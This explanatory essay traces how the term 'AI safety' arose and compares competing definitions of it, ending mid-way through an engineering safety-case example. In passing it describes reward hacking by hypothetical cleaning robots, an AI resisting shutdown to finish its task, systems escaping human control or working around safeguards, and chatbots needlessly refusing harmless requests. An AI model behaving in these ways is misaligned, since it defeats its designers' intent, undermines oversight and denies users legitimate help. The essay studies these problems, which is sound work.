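# What "AI safety" means to different audiences, and what the name signals about the field

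## Where the term "AI safety" came from

"AI safety" is the usual name for work that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. Researchers use the term for a field of study, companies for a quality of their products, and governments for an area of policy. Some people who use it are thinking of a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a driverless car that hits someone, while others are thinking mainly of the chance that a future AI system kills everybody.

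The term is confusing even inside the field. David Krueger (2026), in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, recalls a researcher telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. The confusion matters because people fund, join, regulate and dismiss a field partly based on what they think its name means. A minister who pays for an "AI safety" institute may expect product testing when half the staff came to prevent human extinction.

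A few terms need explaining before the history. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Superintelligence usually means a system that can do it far better than any person. AI ethics is a research community that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms AI causes now. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many of its members also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Extinction would end humanity's future, so longtermists had a reason to take an interest in AI as a possible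 cause.

### Before the name

Concern about the dangers of machines that can outperform their designers is older than the term "AI safety". The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* published his argument in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He started from checkers programs, the best of which could learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener concluded that machines could overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this made them dangerous as well as useful.

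He had two dangers in mind. The first was that a machine may act so fast that its operators don't realize in time that they should switch it off. The second was a badly chosen goal. A bottle factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine that learned strategy from war games could choose a plan that wins by the games' scoring but loses the country. He wrote that if we can't interfere once the machine is running, we had better be certain that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This requirement is very close to what researchers now call alignment.

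Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces today's existential-risk sense of safety to this article and reads it as a warning that capable machines may question human control and then reverse it. The article partly supports this reading. Wiener wrote that the dominance of the machine was coming nearer, and he compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up running their Roman masters. But most of the article is about the dangers of machine speed and bad goals, neither of which requires a machine to rebel.

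The next name to catch on was "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the design features he thought a benevolent artificial mind would need. A short introduction from May of that year, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". The word "safe" appears in the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI* only as one adjective in a list, between "benevolent" and "helpful".

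It is hard to say exactly when "AI safety" became the usual term. *Reducing long-term catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence* (Yudkowsky et al., 2010) still called the problem "AI risks" and proposed Friendly AI as the answer. The risk it described was an "intelligence explosion", in which machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter and far surpass human intelligence. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, a news item published on 11 January 2015 by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), called Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser "AI safety researchers" without explaining the term. So the phrase probably spread within this small group in the early 2010s, and the people using it then were mainly concerned with superintelligence.

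The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book soon became the standard reference for the argument that a very capable system with the wrong goal could be catastrophic. Computer scientists who wrote about the risks of AI in the next two years cited it, some of them reluctantly.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. People now remember it as the first big AI safety conference, but its title was "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Galef (2015) announced it in *AI Conference* on 11 January without using the word "safety". The institute's page about the event from October is headed *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute,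 2015).

The programme included sessions on the labour market, when human-level AI might arrive, and the law on autonomous systems, including who pays when a self-driving car crashes. Bostrom and Elon Musk were among the speakers at the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky was on its panel. The Future of Humanity Institute's report on the weekend listed "AI safety researchers" as one group of guests, alongside AI researchers, lawyers and economists. Musk then provided $10 million for research on the future impacts and safety of AI.

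The open letter that followed is dated 28 October 2015 on the organisers' website, but Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it on 11 January, the same day as the CSER item. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), contains neither "AI safety" nor "existential". Its signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and explained this as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This goal was hard to object to, and few people did. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Yudkowsky both signed the letter, as did more than 8,000 others eventually.

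The detail was in a companion paper. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted a list that had come out in *AI Magazine* in 2015. The short-term half covers unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and then four technical topics:

- verification, or whether the engineers built the system right;
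- validity, or whether they built the right system;
- security against manipulation by outsiders;
- control by humans once the system is running.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates validity. If it is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

The long-term half covers the same four topics for systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. On control, for instance, Russell and colleagues point out that a system with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the task if it is off. Repeating the topics made the long-term concerns easier to accept, because a reader who agreed that a self-driving car needs verification had already accepted part of the argument for verifying a superintelligence.

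### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The name itself reached mainstream machine learning the following year, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues published a long technical paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in June 2016. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of such accidents. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated most of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

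Sometimes the designer has written down the wrong goal. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because nothing in its goal mentions vases. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of negative side effects. The natural fix is to penalize the robot for changing its environment, but they show that such a penalty is hard to design. If it grows with the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the room, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$, the robot also has a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But that is a poor baseline if the robot is already carrying something heavy, because doing nothing could mean dropping it.

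A written goal can also fail through reward hacking, where the system scores well without doing the job. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its vision. If the designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain.

Scalable oversight is a different problem, in which the designer knows what good work looks like but checking it takes too much effort to do often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside a stray phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object on the floor. It has to learn from a few careful answers and many signals that are easier to get but less reliable.

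The remaining two problems can arise even when the goal is correct. Safe exploration concerns systems that learn by trial and error. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift concerns a system that learns from one distribution of data and then has to work with another. A robot that learned to clean in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. The aim is for the system to do well in the new setting most of the time and to know when it is doing badly.

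*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions superintelligence mainly to set it aside, arguing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" and that doing so could lead to needlessly speculative discussion. It lists fairness, privacy and transparency as related problems that are worth studying but outside its scope. Its five problems have remained in use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats them, including the robot example, but adds that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues had widened "safety" to cover monitoring and systemic effects.

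### Krueger's account of the name

Krueger thinks the field adopted "AI safety" around 2015 as a strategy to legitimise work on existential risk, by broadening it to include things like "making self-driving cars not crash". His example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei and colleagues thank him for feedback on the paper, so he was close to the events, but this is one participant's view from about a decade later.

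Some parts of his account are more accurate than others. The name was older than he suggests, at least among insiders, as the CSER item shows. It looks more like people extended an existing name in 2015 and 2016 than adopted a new one. He also attributes the discussion of autonomous vehicles to the wrong paper. Amodei and colleagues mention them only in passing, while Russell and colleagues discuss them at length. The 2016 paper has "AI safety" in its title, but its agenda is much narrower than that of the 2015 letter and its companion paper, which don't have the name in their titles.

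The motive is harder to check. The groups did overlap somewhat. Two of the 2016 paper's six authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico and had signed the letter, and Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The wish for respectability was also real. The Future of Humanity Institute was openly pleased that the kind of research it had pushed for was finding "greater attention and acceptance in the AI community". But none of these people wrote that they had picked the word "safety" to gain respectability. Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason for sticking to present-day systems, which was that the work would be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

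Krueger once gave a milder explanation. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) observed that most work relevant to existential risk also bears on smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it through those problems "for the sake of concreteness". They called this "a feature, not a bug". Both explanations could be true, either of different people or of the same people at different times.

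Whatever the intention, the name did get wider, and those who had used it for extinction risk found they needed another. Critch and Krueger used "existential safety". They granted that solving a present-day problem, such as making autonomous vehicles safe, might help with far more powerful systems later. It might also give a false sense of security, if the solution stopped working as the systems got stronger. Others moved to "alignment", and by 2021 Krueger was writing in his doctoral thesis that it had become the more popular term. Since then, he says, "AI safety" has drifted back towards meaning existential safety, without losing its wider sense. That explains the researcher who did alignment but not "safety stuff". (Whether some other name would serve better is a separate argument.)

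### Bletchley, November 2023

Governments then took up the term. The United Kingdom held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the first of its kind according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that AI safety had no "universally agreed definition". It defines the term for the summit as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether to one person or to the whole world. This definition seems to cover any harm from AI.

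The summit focused more narrowly on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration uses "safety" in two ways. One paragraph includes it in a long list of concerns, alongside fairness, privacy and bias mitigation, and the next uses it as the general term for what could go wrong with frontier AI, including misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The strongest word it uses for the possible damage is "catastrophic", and the words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear.

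Some people disliked the focus on frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked for a broad definition of safety. It argued that a system's risk depends on where people use it, so even models far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting. US Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking at the time of the summit, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang, who quotes the speech, calls AI safety a "boundary object", a shared term loose enough for different communities to work together without agreeing on what it means.

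The British government also told Parliament that it had launched "the world's first AI Safety Institute", which it has since renamed. Krueger was one of the institute's first two research directors. He recalls that Yarin Gal, who held the same post, described himself as an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher.

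## Three definitions of AI safety and the cases that separate them

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity concerned with engineering safety, had researchers review 333 sources on adopting AI safely in engineered systems. Like the British government, they found no agreed definition of AI safety (*An end to end view of AI safety*, 2026).

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe three competing definitions of AI safety and argue for the broadest. Each definition determines which research belongs to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this matters because a field's boundaries affect who collaborates with whom, which projects get priority and which experts a government consults.

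### The three conceptions

Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. The harm can be of any kind or size, so research on chatbots that insult people counts, and so does research on human extinction. Because the definition includes development, it also covers harm that companies do while building a system, such as harm to the workers who process its training data.

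This definition is broad, but it excludes AI research with goals other than reducing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's examples include work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish, perhaps through new forms of political representation. They also exclude research on explaining automated decisions to the people affected, if its purpose is to give them an explanation they deserve rather than to prevent future mistakes. A project with several aims can belong to several fields.

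The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety entirely or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. Some people in this tradition set a very low bar for "safe". *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts an AGI as safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The post takes this standard from Yudkowsky, who wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

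On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and reduces their risk to an acceptable level. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this has to mean more than sharing the goal of preventing harm, or it would be the same as the Safety Conception. They therefore split it into two claims: that safety engineering has distinctive methods, and that work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI.

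### What people say and what they do

Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between manifest and operative concepts. A group's manifest concept is the one its members think they are using when they decide what a word applies to, and its operative concept is the one they actually use. For example, a department might sincerely say that it hires on merit but in practice hire only people from four universities.

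They argue that the Safety Conception is close to the manifest concept of AI safety but is not the operative one. To show that people profess it, they cite published definitions, including the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the opening of Wikipedia's article, which mentions "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences". To show that practice differs, they note that the same Wikipedia article later says the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks". An influential 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues defines machine-learning safety "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, says it exists because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilization has ever faced. A 2024 study of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues found that its members generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events".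 People in the field also often treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to AI safety or separate from it.

This evidence is limited because most of it is what people say in definitions and mission statements. It shows that a second manifest concept is in circulation, but finding the operative concept would require looking at how people behave.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied researchers' behaviour by looking at who writes papers with whom. They took 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% joined people in the same category. Researchers seem to observe a boundary in practice, whatever definition they would give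 if asked. But 51% of these authors had a body of work that matched both sets of keywords, so the two fields are less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests.

There is less evidence that anyone holds the Engineering Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, who propose an approach inspired by safety engineering. But in the passage Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, Weidinger and colleagues want this approach to bring ethics and safety researchers together, so they don't seem to be trying to exclude anyone. Other authors, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge, say only that AI developers should learn from safety engineering, so few people may hold the strict version of the conception.

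### Six cases

The table applies the three definitions to six cases. The definitions classify work, not events, so each row concerns research or policy on the named problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves discuss bias, weapons, loss of control and governance, and the other verdicts follow from their definitions.

| Work on... | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
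|---|---|---|---|
| a self-driving car that crashes | In. Crashes injure and kill people. | Out. The cars exist now, and one crash is not a catastrophe. | In. Engineers can list the hazards, estimate how likely they are and redesign the car. |
| a hiring tool biased against women | In. Discrimination is a harm. | Out. The harm is serious but not catastrophic. | Partly in. Testing the tool for errors is engineering. Working out what fairness requires is not. |
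| a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon | In. The weapon could hurt people. | Depends on the weapon. Help with a pandemic virus counts, and help with a pipe bomb does not. | In. Testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, and developers filter its training data and answers. |
| a chatbot that refuses to tell a joke | Usually out. A needless refusal is annoying but rarely harms anyone. | Out. Nothing catastrophic is at stake. | Out as a hazard. Engineers might still record it as a false alarm by a safety filter. |
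| a future system that escapes human control | In. The harm could be enormous. | In. This is the central case. | Partly in. Experiments on badly specified goals count. Philosophical arguments about what such a system would want do not. |
| a law that makes developers liable for damage | In if the law aims to deter harm. Out if it aims only to compensate victims, which is a matter of justice. | In only if the law targets catastrophes from future systems. | Out. Drafting laws is not an engineering method. |

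No case fits all three definitions without qualification. The weapon case comes closest, and it would fit all three if the table specified a virus and a more powerful future chatbot.

The definitions give different results because the Safety Conception depends on a project's aim, the Catastrophic Conception on the scale and date of the harm, and the Engineering Conception on the method. The escaped system, which many people regard as the typical AI safety problem, only partly qualifies under the Engineering Conception because of how people study it. Much of the work on it is argument about what very capable agents would have reason to do, and no one can run a hazard analysis on a system that hasn't been built.

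The hiring tool is harder to classify than the table makes it look. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, note that engineers have traditionally counted only harm to health, property and the environment as safety issues. Missing out on a job is none of these, so a traditional engineer might not count the case as safety, whatever methods the researchers used. The Ada Lovelace Institute, however, grouped discriminatory hiring algorithms with self-driving car crashes as accidental harms from systems that fail or behave unexpectedly.

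The joke is an awkward case for the Safety Conception. Developers want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, and Roytburg and Miller describe choosing whether to attempt a risky request as a trade-off between the two. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse hateful jokes, and it starts refusing harmless ones too. On this definition, preventing the hateful jokes is safety research, but fixing the needless refusals usually isn't, even if the same people do both by adjusting the same filter. A refusal could count as a harm in other circumstances, such as when someone needs urgent medical information.

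A customer cannot use any of the three definitions to determine whether a particular chatbot is safe. The definitions are for classifying research projects, and judging a product also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### The argument for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception by "conceptual engineering", which means asking which concept it would be best for people to have instead of which one they have now. Their argument goes roughly like this:

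1. A good concept of AI safety should do two jobs. It should explain why the field's typical projects belong together (purpose A), and using it should help to reduce harm from AI (purpose B).
2. The Safety Conception does the first job well. Philosophical work on whether agents would seek power has little in common with technical work on detecting unusual inputs, except that both aim to prevent harm from AI.
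3. The narrower conceptions do it badly. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models, and much of it has no special connection with catastrophe. The Engineering Conception leaves out the work on power-seeking.
4. A broader definition would do it badly too, because it would have to let in projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and then nothing would hold the field together.
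5. The Safety Conception also does the second job best. A community that follows it would choose projects and consult experts purely according to how much they can reduce harm. Either of the narrower conceptions would rule out some useful projects and experts in advance.
6. So the Safety Conception is the best of the available concepts, and researchers and policymakers should adopt it in practice as well as in words.

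The third premise rests on cases where a small harm and a large one have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that some of the feared catastrophes are larger versions of familiar problems. An AI system that permanently disempowers voters by undermining democracy would do on a large scale what misinformation researchers already study on a small one.

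The fifth premise is more doubtful. Part of it is just arithmetic. If $P$ is the set of all possible projects, $C$ is the subset that concerns catastrophes, and $h(p)$ is the harm that project $p$ can be expected to prevent, then

$$\max_{p \in P} h(p) \;\geq\; \max_{p \in C} h(p)$$

because the best project in the whole set can't be worse than the best project in part of it. But this holds only for a community that knows $h(p)$ and chooses accordingly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini build that into their description of the "Safe Scenario", in which the field follows the Safety Conception and funds projects strictly on their merits. A real community with a broad name could just as easily fund whatever was fashionable or easy to measure. The comparison also takes the amount of money and talent as given, when some donors might give only to a field that is about extinction.

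They have two further arguments that don't depend on perfect choices, one of which is about gatekeeping. Two teams might run nearly the same experiment on a present-day model, but on the Catastrophic Conception only the team that connects its results to future systems would be doing AI safety. In practice that will be the team that already believes in the catastrophic risks. This is a fair complaint, but it applies in a milder form to their own definition, which also depends on what a project aims at. Under that definition, a team studying the inside of a model would be doing AI safety if it aimed to prevent harm, but not if it was only curious.

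The other argument concerns "safetywashing", or talking about safety for appearances. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that companies could embrace a definition of safety limited to future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Fearnley and Habli describe the opposite danger, that if "safety" covers every desirable property, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety. Both dangers seem possible, so safetywashing doesn't clearly favour either definition.

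### Too broad, or not specialised enough?

Critics of the broad definition often complain that it covers too much. After the Bletchley summit, John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, said that the declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared AI safety with the work of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, and asked readers to imagine the agency also having to prevent workplace discrimination and deal with layoffs. Fearnley and Habli, who quote both men, do not decide whether the wider meaning is an improvement overall, but they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept could become "operationally meaningless".

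Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that plenty of research falls outside the definition, such as work on legitimacy, justice and flourishing. That answers the charge that the definition is trivial, but it doesn't help the head of a small institute choose between deepfakes, pandemics and data centres' electricity use, all of which the definition includes. It may be unfair to expect a definition to set priorities, though. Nobody expects the word "medicine" to settle how much to spend on colds and how much on cancer. Albergotti's comparison works better against a government agency, which needs a remit it can carry out, than against a field of research.

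International meetings are somewhere in between. In *Breaking Down AI Safety*, Hung (2025) argues that as the AI summits' agenda widened, participants risked confusing different kinds of risk and engaging with each only superficially. He proposes keeping the broad meetings and adding specialised groups, each with a narrow subject and a mix of participants. This is an opinion piece without data on how the summits went, but it suggests that a broad field can still have focused discussions.

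Another worry is that catastrophic risk needs its own specialists, who might be overlooked in a field that covers everything. Krueger recalls that this worry helped popularise the term "AI existential safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini intend their argument to rule out a separate discipline for catastrophic risk, whatever its name. They reply that in the Safe Scenario, work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect it doesn't.

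They give little argument for that suspicion, though much depends on it. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, a research programme that cut this risk by a hundredth of its size would save eight million lives on average ($0.1 \times 0.01 \times 8$ billion), and very little work on present-day harms could compete with that. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the programme would save 80 lives on average. Two people who both accept the Safety Conception could therefore still want to fund completely different things because they disagree about the probability. The definition calls for open argument about that probability, which is an improvement, but it won't bring them closer to agreement.

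The reply also addresses priority more than expertise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social harms and catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, and they think AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. This makes sense where the problems share a cause, as with hate speech and bomb instructions. But when they criticise the Engineering Conception, they say harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. If that is true, it is also a reason to have some people work only on those harms.

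### What the published research is about

Counting papers is one way to test these claims about the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reviews mostly peer-reviewed research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers with a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage of a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". They completed the search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened.

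They found 2,666 papers in the databases and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, which let in some important work that had not been peer reviewed. They then screened titles and abstracts and read the full text of the rest. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, showed no clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers.

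Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the type of risk they address, and some papers fitted more than one type:

| Type of risk | Papers | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers in the data | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring, including models nobody can interpret | 72 | 15.2% |
| Wrong or misunderstood requirements | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control, including goals that don't match human preferences | 57 | 12.0% |
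| Unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error | 54 | 11.4% |
| Deliberate attacks on a model | 49 | 10.3% |
| Conditions that change over time | 47 | 9.9% |
| Undesirable behaviour, including existential risk | 20 | 4.2% |

The 20 papers in the last row include all the papers that discuss existential risk directly, but also mathematical work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction. The review has no single figure for research on ordinary present-day systems, but the table allows a rough estimate. Such research accounts for about 96% of the labels if we leave out the last row, and about 84% if we also leave out the row on control, since some of that work is about future systems. The methods were practical too, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classed 115 papers as applied algorithms and 86 as experiments with simulated agents, but only 15 as philosophy.

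These numbers are good evidence against the idea that AI safety research is mostly about extinction. They are weaker evidence about what people who call themselves AI safety researchers do, because the results partly depend on the search terms. A search for "robust" machine learning finds a lot of papers on noisy data, and many of their authors may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The search also left out most preprints and all the discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on existential risk appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps.

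*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a later study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), shows how much the choice of sources matters. It added 1,397 papers, mainly from the websites of AI companies, research groups and individual researchers, bringing the collection to 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025. Poorly specified systems, a category that includes weak testing, replaced noisy data as the most common concern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh now described safety research as mainly "anticipatory", meaning that it tries to prevent risks from the capabilities AI systems are gaining. Language about catastrophe was one of the things that distinguished these papers from research on AI ethics.

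In a separate article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) draws a policy lesson from the first review. Only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk. She concludes that governments should treat AI safety as the latest in a line of safety fields that includes aviation and medicines, and should require measures such as incident reports and tests against attack. She answers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligence by arguing that aviation safety also developed gradually, through decades of learning from failures. The analogy is limited because people were left to investigate each plane crash, while those who worry about extinction fear that an AI failure might leave no one to investigate it. Kasirzadeh accepts that extinction is a legitimate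 research topic, and argues only that it should not be the sole or most urgent basis for policy.

### A term that different groups can share

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want everyone to work with one concept of AI safety. Wang calls the term a boundary object and thinks it is useful partly because groups already work with different concepts. Wang bases this argument on a comparison of two American documents.

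The first principle of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is "Safe and Effective Systems". The Blueprint asks for narrow limits on the use of data and for independent audits, and it counts discrimination among the harms to prevent. Wang connects this approach with conventional safety science, in which a system is safe if its risks stay below an acceptable threshold in normal use. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, mainly aimed to prevent certain AI models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Its backers worried most about abnormal situations, such as a malicious user or a system that nobody could control.

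A model could therefore be safe by one standard and unsafe by the other. It might be unable to help anybody make a weapon but still mark down job applicants because of their race, or it might pass every audit for fairness and still give a terrorist useful advice. SB 1047 is close to the Catastrophic Conception, although it was written for models that companies might build soon. The Blueprint combines the breadth of the Safety Conception with some of the methods of the Engineering Conception.

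The loose meaning makes cooperation easier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "safe" for a programme that covered civil rights, disruption at work, biological weapons and foreign developers, and people with very different priorities could support it. Wang also warns that once "safety" includes competition with China, limits on chip exports become a safety measure, and people can easily forget that hostility between the two countries might itself make a catastrophe more likely. Wang proposes keeping the meaning open to public argument and continuing to ask whose safety a policy protects.

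If Wang is right, Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a harder task than they suggest. They write as if the field had one operative concept that a better one could replace, but it may have several, each suited to a different group's work. An open meaning also stops being useful when someone has to apply the term. The drafters of SB 1047 had to say which harms would count, and an inspector deciding whether to approve a system needs to know how much risk is too much.

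## AI safety as hazard management, the engineer's reading

Safety engineers have spent decades working out how much risk to accept from reactors, aircraft and brakes, and some think AI developers should use the same methods.

### What engineers mean by "safe"

Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli, who works on safety-critical systems at the University of York, adapts a definition that engineers already apply to other machines.

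He includes "unacceptable" because people can rarely avoid harm completely, so someone has to decide how much risk to tolerate. He regards this as a social decision and wants the people who bear the risk to help make it. He includes "use" because whether software is safe depends on the setting in which people use it. An image classifier that mislabels one photo in a hundred is fine for sorting holiday pictures, but it could kill people if a car relied on it to steer.

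Habli accepts that AI safety covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation, as well as the traditional harms to health, property and the environment, but he wants to keep the specialist methods that engineers developed for physical and psychological harm. He also separates safety from security, treating unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event. A system that pursues a goal nobody intended doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its developers meant no harm but the system might work around their safeguards much as an attacker would.

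Engineers distinguish hazards from risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its definitions from the international ISO/IEC Guide 51. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the simplest version, risk is probability times severity, $R = p \times s$. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person then counts the same as a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a thousand.

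### A worked example

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency braking system, and published its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against using it in a real car, but its safety case shows how the method works.

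SMIRK's radar scans for objects ahead. If the car will hit something in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the car brakes at full power.

The team first specified the conditions in which the system has to work. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The safety case assumes daylight and good weather, so it doesn't cover snow.

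At a workshop, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might fail to detect a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't one, which they call "ghost braking".

The risk analysis rated each hazard by its severity and by how well the driver could control it. Missing a pedestrian is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking is slightly less severe, but the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The analysis concluded that both hazards needed mitigation.

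**Acceptability.** The team then set numerical limits. Within 80 metres, the network had to identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy and raise no more than one false alarm per thousand images. Within 50 metres, it could miss at most 7% of pedestrians. These limits apply to single images, and the camera takes ten a second, so 7% is not the chance of hitting somebody. The team took the 93% from an example in a published method and checked that SMIRK could reach it. The limit therefore partly reflects what was achievable, which is common in engineering but doesn't show what pedestrians would accept.

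SMIRK uses a "safety cage" to prevent ghost braking. Its main part is a second neural network that learned to compress and rebuild the training images. If this network rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike anything in training, so SMIRK doesn't brake. The cage also applies some simple rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground.

Engineers who had not helped to build the network tested it on 208,884 new images. Without the cage, it raised false alarms at a rate of 0.21%, twice the limit. The cage cut this to 0.015%, but it also rejected some real pedestrians, raising the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, which was still within the limit. In 25 simulated crossings SMIRK braked every time, but in two the car still hit the pedestrian. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at about 58 km/h.

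The method made the team measure the conflict between the two hazards and record which way they settled it, but it didn't remove the conflict. Even for one pedestrian on an empty road, the process called for 34 pieces of documentation, data and test results.

### How rare a failure has to be

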